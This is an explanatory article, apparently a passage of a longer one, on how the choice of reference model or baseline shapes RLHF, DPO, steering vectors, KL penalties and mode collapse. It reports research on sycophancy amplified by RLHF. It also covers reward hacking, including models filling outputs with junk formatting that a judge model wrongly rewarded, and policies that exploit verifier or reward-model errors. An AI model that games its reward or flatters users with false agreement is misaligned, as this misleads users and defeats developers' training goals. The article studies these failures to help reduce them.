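# How the choice of reference model or baseline shapes what contrastive alignment methods learn

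## What does it mean to learn from a comparison with a baseline?

Alignment is the work of making a language model behave as its developers and users want. Many alignment methods are contrastive, meaning that they adjust or measure the model's behavior through a comparison instead of directly specifying a good response. They may compare a response that people preferred with one they rejected, the model in training with a saved copy of itself, or the model's internal state on one set of prompts with its state on another. The *baseline* is whatever a method subtracts or compares against. Developers choose it, and a different choice can change what the method learns from the same examples.

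According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), one reason to learn from comparisons is that they provide negative feedback, showing the model which types of response to avoid. A collection of good answers only provides text to imitate.

### Responses as probabilities

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Researchers call the model a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

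A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Real responses are hundreds of tokens long and their probabilities are tiny, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences. If a response's log-probability is 0.69 higher under one model than under another, the first model is twice as likely to produce it.

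The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence extends this comparison from one response to the whole distribution. It averages the log-ratio over responses drawn from one of the two models:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Suppose that a prompt allows only two responses, a plain answer and an apologetic one. A *reference policy*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before the current training, gives each of them probability 0.5. After training, the policy gives the plain answer probability 0.9 and the apologetic one 0.1. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance. If the reference had instead given the plain answer probability 0.99, the divergence of the same trained policy from it would be only 0.14.

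Alignment training usually puts the trained policy first in the formula. Lambert notes that this order heavily penalizes the policy for putting substantial probability where the reference puts little. A policy that split its responses evenly would have a divergence of 1.61 from the 0.99 reference.

### Rewards and preferences

A *reward* is a number that scores a response. It can come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a *reward model*, a network that developers train to predict which of two responses people will prefer. The usual link between rewards and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model:

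P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The prediction is the same for rewards of 102 and 101, because it depends only on the difference between them. Rewards learned from pairs therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 2 can be judged good or bad only by comparison with the scores of the alternatives.

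### Activations and directions

Some methods compare a model's *hidden activations*, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces one list per token, often several thousand numbers long. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the entries.

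Many human concepts correspond roughly to directions. Lambert traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system for representing words as vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A direction can be used as a steering vector or a probe. Developers add a *steering vector* v to the model's activations h while it writes, which changes h to h + v and shifts the output. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses activations to detect whether some property is present. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the data used for both, which consists of positive examples that show the wanted behavior and negative examples that do not.

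### Target minus baseline

The methods share one form:

learning signal = target quantity − baseline quantity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to human comparisons, then trains the policy to increase reward while keeping it close to a reference policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on *preference pairs*, each a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities. Group-based reinforcement learning samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each relative to the group.

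| Method | Target quantity | Baseline quantity | Use of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, reward model | Reward of the chosen response | Reward of the rejected response | Training widens it |
| RLHF, policy | Log-probability of a response under the policy | Its log-probability under the reference policy | Penalty on the reward |
| DPO | Policy margin: log-probability of chosen minus rejected, under the policy | Reference margin: the same gap under the reference policy | Training widens it |
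| Distillation against a reference | Log-probability of a response under the teacher | Its log-probability under the reference model | Reward for the student |
| Group-based reinforcement learning | Reward of one response | Mean reward of the group | Raises or lowers the response's probability |
| Steering vector | Mean activation on positive examples | Mean activation on negative examples | Added to activations |
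| Probe | Activations on positive examples | Activations on negative examples | Sets the classifier's boundary |

The probe fits the form only loosely, because training a classifier means searching for a boundary, not subtracting. But Im and Li show that when such a classifier's weights start near zero, the first training step points roughly along the difference between the two means. Later steps can move the weights away from that direction.

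Comparing a response with a baseline cancels whatever the two share. If all eight sampled answers to an easy question are correct, each one's reward equals the group mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This cancellation also makes DPO practical. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) derives the reward that a policy implies, and the formula contains a sum over every possible response to the prompt. The sum depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's, and nobody has to compute it.

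Any difference between the target responses and the baseline enters the signal, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the target responses are polite, long and true. If we score each feature from 0 to 1, the target is (1, 1, 1). Only the baseline changes in what follows.

| Baseline responses | Politeness, length, truthfulness | Target minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rude, long, true | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
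| Polite, short, true | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Polite, long, false | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Rude, short, true | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| The model's ordinary answers | (0.8, 0.5, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) |

Every target response is true, but truthfulness is absent from the difference in three of the five rows. A developer who wanted politeness and used rude, short answers as the baseline would get a signal that favors length as strongly as politeness. Length is then a *confound*, an unintended property that differs between the two sides. Length also dominates the difference in the last row, even though ordinary answers seem like a neutral baseline. Those answers were already polite and mostly true, so the difference has a cosine similarity of 0.91 with pure length.

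The example is idealized. Real features overlap, and training may change length much more easily than truthfulness, so the changes in the model's behavior may not match the proportions in the signal.

### The same effect in real models

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, give an example with sentences about films. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" contrasts praise with condemnation, while comparing it with "This film lasts two hours" contrasts an opinion with the absence of one. If μ₊, μ₋ and μ₀ are the mean activations on positive, negative and neutral sentences, the two comparisons give the directions μ₊ − μ₋ and μ₊ − μ₀. Subtracting the second from the first cancels μ₊ and leaves μ₀ − μ₋, the difference between the two baselines.

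A comparison can just as easily pick up confounds. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an "age" direction built from prompts about young women and old men changed the gender of the people in the images along with their age. In text, the confound is often wording. *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of how vision-language models handle ambiguous questions, warns that two full responses may differ in length and vocabulary as well as in strategy. It instead uses two versions of a multiple-choice prompt that differ only in the final answer letter. This removes most of the incidental variation, but the direction then comes from a format unlike the open-ended answers it will later steer.

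In a small experiment on ten concepts, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering vectors built from a topically balanced set of examples with vectors built from a set that drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. For a vector centered on the overall mean, the steering score fell from 0.565 with the balanced set to 0.306 with the imbalanced one, and the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. Removing the topic component, using the true topic labels, raised the score to 0.583, which suggests that the topic confound accounts for essentially the whole loss.

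*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) compares a vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. The baseline for both was a neutral instruction to give a decision with reasons. An evaluator model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. Asking for a framework in the prompt separated the two scores by 0.75 to 1 point, but the two vectors produced scores within a few hundredths of each other and sometimes the same answer word for word.

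An instruction to reason as a Kantian differs from a neutral one because it asks for a framework and also specifies which one. Subtracting the neutral baseline therefore leaves both differences in the Kantian vector, and the same is true for a utilitarian instruction. We can write the Kantian vector as s + d and the utilitarian vector as s − d, where s is the part they share and d is the part that distinguishes them. The distinguishing part accounted for only 5–8% of each vector's squared length. Using the utilitarian instruction as the baseline for the Kantian one cancels s and leaves 2d.

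This is good evidence that a vector controls what its contrast varies, whatever the vector is called, but weaker evidence that a better baseline fixes the method. At its natural strength, the distinguishing direction achieved about a tenth of the separation that prompting did, no more than a random direction of the same length as the original vectors. Increasing its strength raised this to between a quarter and four tenths before the quality of the text suffered. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way against a neutral baseline, had much less in common and did steer toward their own tones, so a neutral baseline is not always bad. The experiments covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 32 test situations.

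### Three jobs of a reference

Researchers use the word "reference" for baselines that do quite different work.

One use of a reference model is to limit how much training changes the policy. RLHF does this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference, which is called the *KL anchor* in this role. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the anchor. With β at 0.1, a response that has become eight times as likely as it was under the reference has its reward reduced by 0.21. The anchor is usually the model after instruction tuning, and according to Lambert, the intuition is that this model has a style worth staying close to.

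A reference can also set the zero point from which a method measures. In the preference-training method described in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), zero means that a response is as likely as it was under the reference policy. The chosen response should rise above zero and the rejected one fall below it. A reference can put the zero point in the wrong place, as on the *pessimistic pairs* examined in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), where the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability. If the reference margin is −2 and the policy margin is −1, DPO counts this as an improvement of 1 and its training signal weakens, although the policy still favors the rejected response.

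The choice of zero point also matters for activations. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted filters that retain several directions at once, some on positive sentences alone and others on positive and negative sentences together. They then measured how much of the positive–negative difference in unseen material each filter preserved. For sentiment in the model Gemma 2 2B, the positive-only filter preserved 52.3% and the combined filter 75.5% when each was centered on the mean of its own examples. When both were measured from a common center, the figures were 78.1% and 75.4%, so much of the apparent benefit of negative examples had come from the choice of center.

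The baseline's remaining role is to supply negative examples, which may be rejected responses, failed attempts, or prompts that lack a trait. These examples don't have to come from a fixed collection. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) draws both its positive and negative examples from the policy's own attempts, using an automatic check to sort them.

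One model can play several of these roles at once, and their effects can offset each other. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a common form of distillation as reinforcement learning. The student's reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the reference model's, so the reference sets the zero point. The reference also acts as a restraint, because a KL penalty discourages the student from moving away from it. The two reference terms cancel exactly when β, which sets the relative weight of the reward and the penalty, equals 1, so the choice of reference affects the objective only at other values of β.

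So a baseline can have no effect on the result, as it does there, or decide which feature a method picks up, as it did for the ethical frameworks. Researchers can test how much of what a given method learns depends on the baseline by holding the target fixed, swapping the baseline, and measuring how much the behavior changes.

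## How does the reference policy steer reinforcement learning from human feedback?

RLHF's trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy has an exact solution, so we can calculate how a different reference would have changed the result.

### The policy at the optimum

For a prompt x, the goal is the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses y drawn from π and the second term is the KL penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a compact form of the solution. To reach it, write the reward as β · log exp(r/β) and move it inside the logarithm of the KL term:

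J(π) = −β · E_π[ log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, Z(x), gives one that does:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Substituting π* into the objective leaves

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · D(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

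Training reweights the reference policy's probabilities according to reward. For any two responses A and B, the ratio of their probabilities under the trained policy is the reference's ratio times exp((r_A − r_B)/β). If β is 0.1 and A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 7.4. If the rewards are equal, the ratio does not change, so the trained policy favors whichever response the reference favored.

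A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, but very small probabilities have much the same effect because RLHF learns from responses that the policy samples. In theory, a response with a probability of one in a trillion needs a reward lead of only about 2.8 to reach even odds at β = 0.1, but the policy would need about a trillion samples to produce it. A neural network can generalize from related responses, but training still has trouble restoring kinds of response that a low-diversity reference has nearly lost.

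### How a reference changes what a biased reward teaches

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the optimum above to work out when RLHF makes it more common. (Their paper uses the symbol β for the inverse of the penalty strength.) Let g be 1 for a response that shows some behavior and 0 for one that does not. Then

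change in the rate of the behavior = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Cov_ref is the covariance under the reference policy, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A behavior becomes more common if it tends to occur with a high exponentiated reward among the responses the reference policy already gives.

For a yes-or-no behavior the covariance splits into parts. Suppose the reference shows the behavior with probability p, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over responses with and without it. Then

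change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

The rewards determine the direction of the change, but its size also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the reference policy's probability of showing the behavior. This product is largest when the reference is evenly divided and close to zero when it nearly always does one thing. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the reward has almost nothing to amplify when the base policy stays confident in its knowledge whatever the user believes.

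Suppose that agreeing with a false belief earns exactly 1 more reward than correcting it, and that β is 1. With the same reward model, training moves a reference that agrees 30% of the time to about 54%, and one that agrees 1% of the time to about 2.7%.

| Agreement under the reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
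| 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The reward multiplies the odds of agreeing by the same factor for both references (2.7 at β = 1), but users notice the percentage of agreement, which differs greatly between the two. The table also shows that a good reference holds agreement down only while β is large compared with the reward gap. By β = 0.1, it makes almost no difference.

When β is very large, the optimization pressure is weak and the formula simplifies to

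change ≈ Cov_ref(g, r) / β

which for a yes-or-no behavior is p(1 − p) times the gap in mean reward, divided by β. At β = 10 the approximation gives a rise of 2.1 percentage points from 30%, which matches the exact answer.

The gap in mean reward can wrongly predict which behavior spreads under stronger optimization pressure. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement always earns 1, while most corrections earn nothing and a few earn a great deal. If 1% of corrections earn 5, agreement has by far the higher mean. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 39% at β = 2 but falls to 1.4% at β = 0.5, because the exponential gives the rare excellent corrections so much weight. Conversely, a few very high-scoring sycophantic answers could spread sycophancy even if the reward model penalizes it on average.

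### Selecting instead of training

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the reference and keep the one with the highest reward. This too reweights the reference. Let U be the share of the reference's responses that score no higher than a given response. Then

change in the rate of the behavior = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

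Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. No response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With N = 4, the top-scoring response becomes four times as likely and a response of median reward becomes half as likely. If agreeing responses always outscore corrective ones, best-of-4 sampling raises the agreement rate to 76% when the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, but only to 3.9% when it agrees 1% of the time. These figures are exact for best-of-N sampling, whereas reinforcement learning only approaches its optimum.

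### Does real sycophancy follow the formula?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an ideally trained reward model has a mean reward gap between agreeing and corrective responses equal to the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. A uniform 73% preference for agreement produces the gap of 1 used above. To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual benchmarks and added pressure from the user. The user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

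The agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the reward models, so the larger ones did no better.

The comparison has the same kind of confound as steering vectors. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may differ in confidence or warmth as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style rather than agreement.

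The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This match is not surprising, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses, but it shows that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point, but this comparison of a single pair of models only loosely supports the theory's account of training.

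The same mathematics suggests a remedy. On prompts that convey a false belief, developers could subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response:

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

In the running example λ is 1, which cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to its rate under the reference. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all policies that don't raise agreement above that rate, so it otherwise differs from that optimum as little as possible.

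Shapira and colleagues did not test this penalty, although they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty needs a detector for both explicit and implicit agreement, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Setting a separate λ for each prompt would also be impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one λ for all prompts. Because the penalty targets the reference's own rate of agreement, a reference that agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time produces a policy that does the same.

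### When staying close does not protect

The usual argument for keeping the policy near the reference is that its responses will then resemble those the reward model was trained on, for which the reward is accurate. However, KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, so it doesn't distinguish improvements from harmful changes of the same size.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt that has three possible responses. Two are common, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third is the least acceptable and has a probability of only 2% under the reference, but it earns the highest reward because of a spurious feature. The reward model would look informative on ordinary samples. Yet if the third response's reward exceeds the others' by 3.9β, the optimal policy gives it half of all the probability.

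*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error. It proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero, but are no more useful than the reference. Heavy-tailed means that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

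Suppose that, under the reference, the probability of a reward error larger than t is exp(−√t). A new policy copies the reference, except that one in every 100,000 responses has an error above 1,000,000. Its average reward rises by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.01, because KL averages the log-ratio over the new policy's responses, and very few of them have such large errors. If the probability had been exp(−t) instead, the same change would have produced a KL divergence of about 10.

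Anchoring to the reference policy works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility itself is light-tailed and unbounded. Kwa and colleagues show that under these conditions, average utility grows without limit as β falls.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found rewards that were mostly consistent with light tails. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found none worth exploiting, since a policy that used the best sequence for 1% of its answers would gain only about 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. The theorem shows that bad low-KL policies can exist, but not that training finds them. They acknowledge, however, that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of utility, so the reassuring result may not apply either.

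In a follow-up, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence. KL is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, while order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average ratio. One enormous ratio can therefore dominate the order-2 divergence even if it arises once in 100,000 responses. For the policy in the example above, this divergence is about 977. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the reward can inflate, for a family of tails that includes exp(−√t). In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the training reward closer to a trusted one than a KL penalty did.

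Bounded rewards cannot have heavy tails, but they can still reinforce wrong answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study rewards from an automatic check that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Both kinds of accepted answer earn a reward of 1, so the ratio between them at the KL-regularized optimum is the same as under the reference policy. If a third of the accepted answers were wrong before training, a third are still wrong afterward, and the policy produces these wrong answers more often because it produces more accepted answers overall.

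Actual training can do worse than this. In a language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues saw reward rise while correctness fell. Their analysis of training without a KL term shows how this can happen. Because responses share parameters, an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor wrongly accepted answers even more. They also prove that no method that relies only on the automatic check, even with a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without losing correct ones. That guarantee requires extra information about which answers are truly correct.

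### Moving the anchor

A fixed reference can also limit improvements that developers want. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that training on automatically checked tasks tends to stall after a few hundred steps, as the accumulated divergence from the reference comes to dominate the objective. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) addresses this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy.

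*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes such a reset. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight runs, with β at only 0.0001. Toward the end of the first run, training became unstable and validation scores fell. NVIDIA reset the reference and resumed with the same settings, and the scores improved again. The final model beat its starting point by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. We can't confidently credit much of that gain to the resets, because each one also cleared the optimizer's internal state, and later runs changed the data, the reward and the number of samples.

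At the theoretical optimum, resets do nothing that a weaker penalty would not. Each round multiplies the current policy by exp(r/β), so after t rounds the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β)

which is the optimum of a single run with β/t. The original reference still shapes the result, but its hold weakens with every round. In the sycophancy example, a policy that starts at 1% agreement moves to 2.7% after one round at β = 1, to 17% after three and to 60% after five.

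Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether resetting the reference model is equivalent in practice to keeping it fixed and tuning β. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a stronger reward model. With a one-billion-parameter model, a fixed reference and a tuned β, the summaries beat human-written ones 62.2% of the time. Resetting the reference raised this to 78.1%, which no fixed β matched.

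The benefit varied by model and task. Resets also beat a fixed reference with two of the other three models on this task, and roughly tied with it on the third (82.0% against 82.5%). On general instructions, they did slightly better at one of three model sizes, slightly worse at another and clearly worse at the third (49.2% against 52.8%). In the summarization tests, a moving reference did not consistently improve DPO.

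Ackermann and colleagues argue that the path training takes matters even if the end point is the same, because each long round settles into a flat region, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward, and reward models are more accurate there. In one of their runs, the reward model's error fell as training settled between resets.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, in which training against a fixed anchor can temporarily lose the best responses. Suppose the policy gives three responses with probabilities of 15%, 70% and 15%, and their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each step raises a response's internal score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average, here 0.78. The best response gets 0.15 × 0.22 =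 0.033, while the most common response, which is nearly as good, gets 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.084. The average reward goes up, but the best response becomes less likely. As its probability falls, the updates that could make it more likely again also shrink.

Huang and colleagues prove that this can become severe even when the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six and the training has no sampling noise. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum reward can then grow exponentially in 1/√ε. A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak to allow a near-optimal policy, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back strongly only once the best response's probability is close to zero.

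Resets allow a strong penalty in each round and large progress over many rounds, and the required number of steps grows only polynomially. The full guarantee covers simplified algorithms that adjust a linear layer on top of fixed features, so it may explain what happens in a full language model, but this has not yet been shown.

### Training without a KL term

According to Lambert, a KL penalty toward a reference model is still the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026. But Ackermann and colleagues report that some developers of reasoning models, including those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, dropped the penalty to let the policy move further, while others, including Kimi's, kept it for stability. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, removed it because the policy and the reference together did not fit in the memory of their two GPUs.

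*Learn from the Gap* (2026) attributes the trend to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a response's probability relative to the policy that generated it. Because this baseline moves along with the policy, clipping does not limit the total distance from the starting model. The starting model still matters because it determines which responses come first in training.

Whether dropping the penalty does harm seems to depend on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school math, with rewards from either a rule that checked the answer or a language model judge, and measured true accuracy in both cases.

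| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty brought no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points. With the judge, training without a penalty left the larger model far worse than before any training. Without a penalty, Ackermann and colleagues saw outputs filled with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. This fits the theory, in which the penalty is worth using only when the reward is wrong about responses far from the reference.

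The same researchers also tested a defense that uses no reference model, a penalty on the size of the training gradient. It beat the KL penalty in all four settings, reaching 67.8% in the last.

The KL term can also stabilize training without preserving anything from the original model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch, so there was no earlier model worth staying close to, and penalized divergence from the copy that had generated the latest batch of responses. Without the penalty, errors in a sparse-reward task increased over training instead of decreasing. *Scaling Up RL* defends a small penalty on similar grounds. It suggests that arguments for dropping the term mostly concern base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas its own model could already reason coherently.

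Many implementations do not optimize the stated objective, which further complicates comparisons of training with and without the penalty. Software cannot compute the exact KL divergence over whole responses, so it estimates the divergence from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that an accurate estimate can still give the wrong gradient. If developers add the log-ratio between policy and reference directly to the training loss, its average gradient is zero, so on average it does not pull the policy toward the reference, whatever the value of β. In the paper's experiments, this version was often unstable.

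The version common in GRPO, the standard form of group-based reinforcement learning, also has a biased gradient. Shah and colleagues' formula implies that this gradient is, on average, the token-level gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. The swapped divergence penalizes the policy more for abandoning what the reference does than for trying what the reference avoids. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient, and Shah and colleagues found that models trained this way did better both on the mathematics they were trained on and on unrelated science questions.

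## What happens when the reference policy has lost its diversity?

In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable responses. For *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative from a DPO-trained model. The model kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship.

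KL-regularized training can end in mode collapse for two reasons. The reference policy may have already collapsed, in which case the trained policy inherits its lack of diversity, or the training objective may cause the collapse even though the reference is diverse. A more diverse reference does little to prevent the second kind of collapse.

### Inherited and produced collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, separate the two effects by putting the earlier formula for the ratio between two responses at the optimum into logarithms:

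log [π*(A) / π*(B)] = log [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (r_A − r_B) / β

The first term on the right comes from the reference and the second from the objective.

Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A and B. The reference gives A a probability of 0.09 and B a probability of 0.01, and the remaining 0.90 goes to wrong answers. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, training with β at 0.1 raises A to about 90% and B to about 10%. B becomes ten times as common, so training hasn't suppressed it, but the odds between A and B stay at 9 to 1 because both earn the same reward. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't change those odds.

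Small differences in reward have a very different effect:

| β | Odds of A to B, equal rewards | A's reward higher by 0.1 | B's reward higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 8.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 to 1 | 198,000 to 1 | 1 to 2,400 |

At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by about 22,000. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it multiplies them by more than 10⁴³. A reward model rarely gives two equally good essays exactly the same score, so a weak penalty can concentrate nearly all the probability on one of them even when the reference is diverse.

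When the rarer answer also has the higher reward, which answer the trained policy favors depends on β. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a policy over 100 possible outputs, two of which marked high-reward regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1, but the reference made the lower-reward output about 6.7 times as likely. The formula predicts a switch in preference at β = 0.132. Consistent with this, the trained policy favored the lower-reward output at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10. The two outputs are equally likely only at the switching point, and by β = 0.01 the formula makes the higher-reward output ten billion times as likely as the other.

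Maximizing reward with no KL penalty turns the model into a degenerate distribution, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The penalty prevents this, but it still allows a less severe collapse. Researchers still often describe it as protection against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ also satisfies it, and no user would ever see a response that unlikely.

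### A bonus for rare good answers

To make A and B equally likely, the two terms in the formula must cancel. B therefore needs a reward advantage of

r_B − r_A = β · log(0.09 / 0.01)

which is 0.22 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues build this bonus into a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch of sampled responses, the developer sets a threshold for a good response and picks as the anchor z the good response that is most likely under the reference. Every other good response y then receives the reward

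r(z) + β · log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

while responses below the threshold keep their original reward. At the optimum, all the good responses have the same probability.

For ordinary RLHF, the developer can get the same gradient without the bonus by giving each good response the anchor's reward and using the anchor's reference probability in the KL penalty. MARA can thus be seen as correcting the baseline so that all good responses have the same reference probability.

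MARA has three limitations. It discards differences in quality above the threshold, it cannot reward a response that the policy never samples, and it equalizes the probabilities of individual strings rather than ideas. An idea with a thousand good phrasings would therefore end up with a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a 3-billion-parameter model that had to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

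They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with a reward model and evaluated it on creative prompts, using ten responses per prompt.

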